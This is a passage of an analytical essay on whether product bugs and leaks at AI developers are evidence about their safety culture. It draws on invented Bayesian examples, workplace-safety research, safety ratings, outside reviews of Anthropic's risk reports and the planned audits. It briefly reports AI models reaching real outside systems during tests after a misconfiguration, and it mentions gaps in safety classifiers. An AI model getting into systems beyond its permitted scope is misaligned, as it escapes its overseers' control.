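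But Schneier and Yudkowsky both describe the skill as uncommon and hard to teach. If so, many well-run companies must have teams without it, and finding one such team is weak evidence that a company is unusual. Even one person may have the skill only some of the time. A programmer who had founded a company commented on Schneier's essay that building things and looking for ways to break them had to happen on different days.

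### How far one bug should move an estimate

The critic and the defender disagree about a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. If every company is equally likely to have a bug, the ratio is 1 and the bug is no evidence about culture. The defender thinks the ratio is somewhat above 1.

The following numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there are 200 AI companies, and the people who build the app have a weak culture at 100 of them and a sound one at the rest. Before we see any bugs, a given company has a 50% chance of being one of the weak ones.

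| | Weak companies with the bug | Sound companies with the bug | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a company with the bug is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common bug | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.5 | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |
| Telling bug | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 4 | 60 ÷ 75 = 80% |

A bug that rarely occurs at companies with a sound safety culture can be better evidence of a weak culture than a bug that is common at both kinds of company. This can be true even if the first bug is the less common of the two at companies with a weak culture.

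The result also depends on the starting estimate, so two people who interpret a bug the same way can still reach different conclusions about the company. Someone who thinks only 20% of companies have a weak culture should put the chance that this company has one at 27% after seeing the common bug and at 50% after seeing the telling one.

With these numbers, the absence of the common bug is stronger evidence than its presence. Of the 50 companies without the bug, 10 are weak, so learning that a company lacks it lowers the chance that the company is weak from 50% to 20%. This inference works only if outsiders would have found out about the bug, and small leaks are easy to miss.

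To interpret the ChatGPT leak, we most need to know how many carefully run companies used the same library and exposed data because of it. The critic is right if most of them did, and the defender is right if their own checks caught the stray replies. But a company whose checks worked would have had little reason to publish anything, so the public record can't show which of them is right.

### Several bugs with one cause

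People who distrust a developer often point to a long list of bugs. If the bugs are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Three common bugs, each with a ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise the chance that the developer's safety culture is weak from 50% to 77%. Three telling bugs would raise it from 50% to above 98%.

If one mistake caused all three problems, they count as one bug. Suppose a faulty server setting makes chats disappear, breaks search and empties the sidebar. Once the setting is wrong, the other symptoms follow at sound and weak companies alike, so each further symptom has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The estimate should stay at 60% for a common mistake, or 80% for a telling one.

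Yudkowsky's dialogue has a similar example about defences. Hiding seven keys in seven places is only a little safer than hiding two, because an attacker who has found a way to read the whole disk can get all seven at once.

Bugs can share a cause without anyone outside the company knowing. ChatGPT had four incidents affecting conversations in 29 hours around the start of December 2026, and counting them as four independent signs of carelessness would be rash. The cause can also lie outside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents in 2026 that involved security tests of their models, and *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one outside vendor connected them. Three incidents connected by one vendor are weaker evidence of a careless industry than three separate failures would be, but they are still some evidence,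 since each company chose the vendor and was responsible for supervising it.

### Whether small failures foretell large ones

The inference also assumes that a company's small failures are a guide to its large ones. Workplace safety specialists have argued about this since 1931, when H. W. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He thought small and large accidents had mostly the same causes, so that preventing the small ones would also prevent the large ones.

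Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls this a myth. He looked for the original research and could not find it. Even the co-author of a later edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. The claim also changed between editions without explanation. In the first, all 330 accidents had the same cause. By the third, they were accidents "of the same kind and involving the same person". Heinrich eventually wrote that the ratio came from more than 5,000 cases. That would have required over 4,500 records of accidents that hurt no one, and companies rarely kept such records.

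The ratio also cannot apply to every hazard. It implies a 10-in-11 chance of escaping injury, which is wrong for a builder who falls from the tenth floor. And Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer as "major", so most of the cases at the top of the triangle were not deaths, let alone disasters.

Manuele's best evidence comes from American insurance claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims for less than $2,000 fell the most. Those for $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much, and those above $50,000 about a fifth as much. Serious injuries therefore fell much less than minor ones, but they did fall, which is compatible with a weak link between the two.

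A larger study supports part of Heinrich's claim. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) followed more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years. Workplaces with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death, and the link was stronger when the earlier incidents were more severe. Whether the pattern formed a triangle depended on the definition of severity.

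The study did not test whether small and large accidents have the same causes. A site full of heavy machinery could have more bruises and more deaths than an office even if its managers were more careful. An inspector choosing a site could still treat the bruises as a warning, but not as proof that the managers were careless. Similarly, an AI developer with a very complicated product could have more bugs than a developer with a simple one without being more careless.

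Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan also tested this directly in software. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (2015) used six years of records from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, to check whether files with many ordinary bugs before a release later turned out to have security flaws. The link was real but weak. A file's size and its earlier security bugs generally predicted later flaws better than any category of ordinary bug did. The files with the most bugs for their length were not the ones with the most security flaws for their length.

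This study compared files within one project, so it cannot show whether companies with buggy apps have more security flaws than other companies. But it gives a reason to separate kinds of bugs before drawing conclusions. An exposed database is better evidence about a developer's security than a frozen window. By the same reasoning, an exposed database should be better evidence about whether the developer can protect its models from theft than about whether it tests them properly for dangerous behaviour.

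### BP's injury record

The oil company BP made a serious mistake about small failures. On March 23, 2005, an accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and known as the Baker Panel, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy to prevent leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The Panel found that BP took this improvement as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too,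 which gave the company a false sense of confidence.

The two kinds of safety require different work. Handrails and driving rules prevent injuries, but they don't fix a corroded pipe or a broken alarm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident itself, called on BP to measure its safety performance with new indicators.

Keeping a chat app reliable and testing a model for safety may be very different kinds of work. Engineers prevent lost conversations with version checks and backups. They need specialised tests to learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and their managers must be willing to act on the results.

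However, BP's mistake was to be reassured by a good record. Its case is therefore a stronger argument against trusting a developer because its app works well than against worrying about one because its app works badly.

### Whether care is uniform across a company

The Baker Panel also compared BP's refineries with one another, using interviews, a workforce survey and technical reviews. It found that each refinery had its own safety culture. Managers and workers had a very open and trusting relationship at Cherry Point, in Washington State, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. These refineries belonged to the same company, were in the same country and did the same type of work. An app team and a model safety team do quite different work, so their safety cultures could easily differ more.

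But the Panel found some of the same weaknesses at all five refineries, including the good ones. At each, people sometimes tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious risks. The Panel also criticised BP's leaders for not making clear what they expected on process safety and not holding managers accountable for it. The Chemical Safety Board likewise blamed deficiencies at every level of the corporation.

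Amy Edmondson, who studies organisational behaviour, compared how openly nurses and doctors in eight hospital units dealt with mistakes. She found differences even between wards of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says that this is "not an 'organizational culture' effect" and belongs to groups of typically four to 20 people. Much of the difference depended on the nurse manager in charge.

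These findings suggest that how uniform a behaviour is across a company depends on who controls it. Top managers set budgets, deadlines and the conditions for a launch, so if one of those decisions causes a fault, similar faults are likely elsewhere. But whether a junior engineer feels able to admit a mistake may depend on one supervisor. Nothing published shows why OpenAI left out the ownership check in 2023, but if executives had refused time for security work, the omission would be much stronger evidence about the company's safety culture than if one team had not thought of the check.

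Even a bug that is strong evidence about the app team's culture is weaker evidence about model safety if the two are only loosely related. In the invented example, suppose the bug raises the chance that the app's builders have a weak culture from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that 70% of companies with a weak app culture do poor work on model safety, compared with 50% of companies with a sound one. The bug then raises the chance that the company does poor work on model safety only from 60% to 66%.

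- Before the bug, the chance of poor safety work is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%.
- After the bug, it is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

The bug raised the first estimate by 30 points and the second by only 6. The second would have risen by the full 30 if care were uniform across the teams, and not at all if the teams had nothing in common. Even a little direct evidence about a developer's safety work can therefore be worth more than a long list of bugs.

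### Failures a company decides to accept

A company can also leave a bug in place on purpose. Engineers can't fix everything, and fixing a window that is awkward to drag takes time away from more serious problems. A developer with good judgment would let some minor failures continue. Such a developer could have an irritating app and excellent safety work because it had put its best people on safety.

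Miers (2026) describes the same practice in security. Miers mostly blamed the 2026 incidents in which AI models got into outside systems during tests on engineers who moved too fast and misconfigured their test environments. But Miers added that big companies routinely postpone fixing less urgent flaws, and that they judge urgency partly by estimating what human hackers can do. AI can now find and combine minor flaws faster than any human, so a flaw that was reasonable to postpone a few years ago may no longer be. AI developers should be the first to see this, since they know what their own models can do.

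Security specialists have an older objection to accepting small failures. Yudkowsky quotes a blog post about companies that sent automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. They must have assumed that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The post's advice is to avoid such "harmless failures" even when nobody can see how they could do harm. The ChatGPT shared-link flaw of October 2026 was similar, because the attack combined several permissions that would have done little damage alone.

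Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a company is deliberately tolerating bugs or neglecting them by comparing repair times. A company that sets priorities well will leave trivial bugs alone for months but fix data exposures almost at once, while a careless company is slow to fix serious flaws too. OpenAI's quick repair of the shared-link flaw is consistent with sensible priorities, at least in that case.

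The defence is also weaker when other people bear the risk. Accepting a weak access rule puts users' privacy at risk without giving them a say, whereas a developer that accepts a slow app risks its own sales.

### Openness as evidence

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer errors in giving patients drugs. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units by reading patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

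Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. Two results support it. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates. The correlation with coaching was also higher for errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than for errors that also showed up in the charts (0.31, which could be chance in such a small group).

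The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledges that it could not separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected. The study shows that a count of known errors can rank teams in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that open units were safer.

Counts of AI developers' incidents have the same problem, because a company that discloses more of its faults appears to have more of them. Much of what outsiders know about Claude's faults comes from Anthropic's own detailed accounts, and it would be unfair to hold those faults against the company while ignoring a rival that publishes two-line notices.

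A candid postmortem is still only modest evidence of a healthy culture. Companies write them for customers, often after weeks of complaints, as Anthropic did in 2025 and 2026. A disclosure is stronger evidence when it reveals something people didn't already know. In 2023, after users had noticed the titles of other people's chats, OpenAI disclosed that payment details might have leaked too. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, although privacy law limited its freedom to stay silent.

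Edmondson studied whether staff tell each other about mistakes. Outsiders rarely see this at an AI company, and the company's public posts are a poor substitute. Its engineers could be afraid to report a near miss even if it publishes excellent postmortems, and they could discuss every near miss even if it publishes nothing.

### The features that carry most information

The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, is a useful model of how to infer a company's security culture from an incident. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of more than 500 people, including the Secretary of Commerce. The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and gave seven reasons.

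Besides the break-in itself, the Board drew on interviews with 20 organisations and Microsoft's full cooperation. Nobody judging ChatGPT from the outside has that kind of cooperation from OpenAI. The Board's seventh reason, that Microsoft's products are so important that the company must meet the highest standards, is a reason to demand more of Microsoft, not evidence about its culture. The other reasons include good examples of what makes a failure informative.

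A missing basic check is strong evidence about a developer's safety culture when comparable companies had that check. The Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The critic in the ChatGPT discussion asked for this type of evidence, and the defender could offer only a guess about Gmail. A failure is also stronger evidence when the missing check would have been easy. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, two years before the intrusion. It was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the intruders use it to open business and government accounts as well.

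**Recurrence.** The Board also cited a separate intrusion by hackers working for a different country, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Anthropic's source code for Claude Code leaked in March 2026 for the second time in just over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Someone had included an internal debugging file in a routine public update. Fortune (2026) reports that the leak came days after Anthropic had accidentally revealed an unreleased model. Axios wrote that the code leak deepened questions about security at a company that presents itself as putting safety first.

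Repeated failures are informative when the company had time to learn from the earlier one, unlike several symptoms of a single mistake. Suppose the first leak has a ratio of only 1.5, because anyone can publish the wrong file once. Most sound companies then add an automatic check to their releases, so only 5% of them leak again, compared with 30% of weak ones. This gives the second leak a ratio of 6. The combined ratio is 1.5 × 6 = 9, which raises a 50% estimate that the company is weak to 90%. These numbers are invented too. The leaks exposed Anthropic's own code rather than its users' conversations, so they are more relevant to whether the company can keep its secrets, including its models, than to how it tests those models.

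**Slow repair.** Repair time is informative only if it is measured from when the company knew of the problem and judged against how hard the repair was. Anthropic took weeks to find the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, but those faults were intermittent and hard to reproduce. Failing to act on a clear report is more worrying, as when the people handling Lovable's reports closed researchers' warnings about exposed chats. It also counts against a company if outsiders have to find the problem. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department, which had noticed it using logs that Microsoft provided only to those who paid extra.

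**Concealment.** In September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. By November, it had admitted to the Board that the account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft chose to leave a false statement in public for months, whereas an engineer can forget a check by accident. The people who make such choices may also decide what the public learns about a dangerous model, so concealment is more likely than a coding error to carry over to safety work.

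Calling a failure concealment requires evidence that the company knew something important and hid it or let people believe otherwise. A short notice that gives no cause is not enough. OpenAI publishes many of these, and they may reflect habit or a lack of time. Evidence of concealment usually comes from an investigator with access to internal records, as it did with Microsoft. Few AI product failures have been investigated this way, so the absence of known cover-ups is only slightly reassuring.

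## Checking the inference against developers' safety practice

If careless product work goes with careless safety work, developers with unreliable apps should also do badly when someone examines their safety practice directly. Two organisations rate developers' safety practice, and outside reviewers have examined one developer, Anthropic, in more depth.

### How the ratings work

The broader rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, from July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, how it treats whistleblowers, and what it promises in its safety framework, the published plan for deciding when a model needs stronger protections.

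The institute collected evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. No company scored above a C+. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

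The Index is an awkward test of the inference because it counts user privacy and serious incidents involving a company's products, so a bad product can directly lower a safety score. This probably has little effect on the ranking, since averaging the letter grades for the other five domains leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXSI) in the same order. The Index also gives credit for actions that reflect a company's cooperation and policy views more than how careful it is, such as answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

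A bigger problem is that the Future of Life Institute relies on what companies disclose and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which product bugs are supposed to reveal.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only developers' safety frameworks. In July 2025 it scored them on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it and 100% if the company had exemplary measures in place. Anthropic scored highest, with only 35%.

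Even a good framework is mostly a promise about what the developer will do. The Index's experts, for example, thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

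### Outside reviews of Anthropic

A rating that relies on public documents can't detect what a company has left out of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has been able to examine Anthropic more closely. Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models, and in May 2026 METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). METR then updated its review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to publish.

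The next report came out in August. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR could judge this because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

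The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out Anthropic's doubts and so understated how large the acceleration might be. This lapse in candour is a much more direct sign of how Anthropic handles safety information than a lost conversation would be. It is far less serious than Microsoft's decision to leave a statement uncorrected for months after admitting it was wrong, partly because Anthropic gave METR the document that exposed the difference.

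METR also studied the acceleration itself, with access to internal data from August 12 to October 29. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers can check little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

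Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

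The terms of a review affect how much it can prove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access METR had for its study of acceleration. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

The August report also revealed a failure that looks much like a product bug. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in these filters. As a result, Anthropic raised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

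These filters are part of the product layer, so building them is both product engineering and safety work. Users have no reason to complain about a gap in a filter, just as they have none to complain about a missing access check. This example is better evidence for the inference than any crash or slow window, although it is one case at one company.

Outsiders know about this case only because Anthropic published it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to reveal them all. His opinion of Anthropic improved moderately, on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst.

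### The Anthropic leaks of spring 2026

Developers promise to protect dangerous models from theft. Keeping that promise depends partly on ordinary engineering, such as knowing which of their files are public. Anthropic got this wrong twice in about a week.

In late March 2026, Fortune found that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The files included a draft blog post about Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had not yet announced. According to the security site BeyondMachines, a spokesperson blamed human error in configuring the content management system, the software used to store and publish web pages.

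The second leak exposed the source code of Claude Code. Before publishing a program, developers often use a tool to make its code compact and hard to read. A source map reverses this so that engineers can trace a bug to the original line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that Anthropic included the source map when it published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public site where programmers download software. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found it there on March 31.

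The 59.8-megabyte file let anyone rebuild about 512,000 lines of code, according to TechSpot. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports 1,906 files. Anthropic removed the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*. That article dates the release to March 30, which is consistent with Shou finding it the next day.

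Anthropic confirmed the leak and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and that it was introducing measures to prevent another. The description is fair in that nobody had broken in, but Anthropic's confidential code had still been exposed, and BeyondMachines warned that attackers could study it for ways around the tool's permission checks.

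The second leak is harder to excuse because Anthropic had already exposed Claude Code's source through the same type of file in February 2025 and fixed the problem. An automatic rule blocking the publication of any package containing a source map would have stopped the second leak, so either Anthropic had no such rule or the rule failed.

Neither leak included a model. The code was for Claude Code's harness and command-line interface, and the other files were of interest mostly for what they revealed about Anthropic's plans. A company could sensibly protect its models much more strictly than its blog drafts. The leaks are therefore a reason to ask how Anthropic guards its models, but they don't show how it does so.

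Configuration errors affected safety work too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's models reached real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected tests to the internet. This shows that the same kind of mistake occurs in products and safety work, but that isn't enough to support the inference. Configuration errors caused about a quarter of the severe incidents in Microsoft's records, so one would expect them in almost any part of a large technology company.

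The errors would support the inference if they shared a cause within the company, such as managers who let staff skip reviews to meet deadlines. Nothing published shows that they do. They would also support it if developers with fewer configuration errors in their products made fewer in their safety work too, but nobody has counted both.

### Five developers side by side

The table compares five developers. The first three columns of figures concern safety, and the last gives Ookla's count of the days in the first quarter of 2026 when complaints about the developer's app surged.

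| Developer | Index score, 2026 | Index grade for safety framework | SaferAI score, 2025 | Days of serious disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | 35% | 39 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | 20% | 7 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | 22% | No figure |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | 18% | No figure |

SaferAI has updated its ratings since 2025, so its column is not current. The Future of Life Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a gap as small as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind reflects more than a difference of opinion among a few people.

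Product figures are available for only three developers, and they are some evidence against the inference. Anthropic has the best safety score of the three but the most disrupted app, with 39 days of disruption. Claude's rapid growth probably inflated that count, but its uptime was also slightly worse than ChatGPT's.

This is only weak evidence against the inference. The product ranking puts ChatGPT first, Gemini second and Claude last, which contradicts the safety ranking on two of the three pairs. Three of the six possible orders would contradict it on at least two pairs, so a random order would do so half the time.

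Comparing five companies would be only slightly better. They can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so a random product ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the safety ranking exactly. Weaker agreement is much more likely to occur by chance. The next table measures agreement by the fewest swaps of neighbouring companies needed to turn one ranking into the other.

| Swaps needed | Number of orders | Chance at random |
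|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8% |
| One at most | 5 | 4% |
| Two at most | 14 | 12% |
| Three at most | 29 | 24% |

Someone who tries several product measures and reports the one that best fits the safety ranking is even more likely to find a match. With four unrelated measures, such as uptime, loading time, data leaks and complaints, there is a 39% chance that at least one will produce a ranking within two swaps of the safety ranking by luck.

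The Index and SaferAI rank the companies in the same order, except that SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. Two random rankings would rarely match this closely, but the agreement is weaker support for either rating than it appears because the two are not independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts gave the grades.

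Individual cases support both sides. xAI has the lowest safety score of the five, and it published shared Grok chats to search engines without warning users. DeepSeek also got an F from the Index, and it left a database of users' chats open in January 2025. Anthropic is the obvious counterexample, since it has the highest grade but leaked its own source code twice. Choosing such cases after seeing the scores proves little. Even a perfect match across all nine developers might only mean that companies with more money and staff do better at both kinds of work.

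### The audits due under the White House Accord

Better evidence could come from audits that six companies have accepted. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027 for internal controls, the procedures that make sure people follow a company's rules, such as requiring a second person to approve a release. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29. The six companies include four of the five developers in the comparison, and SpaceX's commitments presumably cover xAI's successor, SpaceXSI.

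Auditors with access to internal records could test the inference in ways outsiders can't. They could list the configuration errors in a company's apps, public releases and safety tests, then check whether the same managers, deadlines or skipped reviews were behind them. They could find out how long the company took to act on each warning and whether staff reported near misses. They could also compare public risk reports with the private versions, as METR did with Anthropic's. If the auditors asked the same questions at all six companies, the answers would be easier to compare than the information in the ratings.

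The timetable makes that harder, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The first auditors may have to choose their own questions, which would make the six reports difficult to compare. If the companies can redact as much as Anthropic did in METR's assessment, outsiders will also have to take the auditors' conclusions largely on trust.
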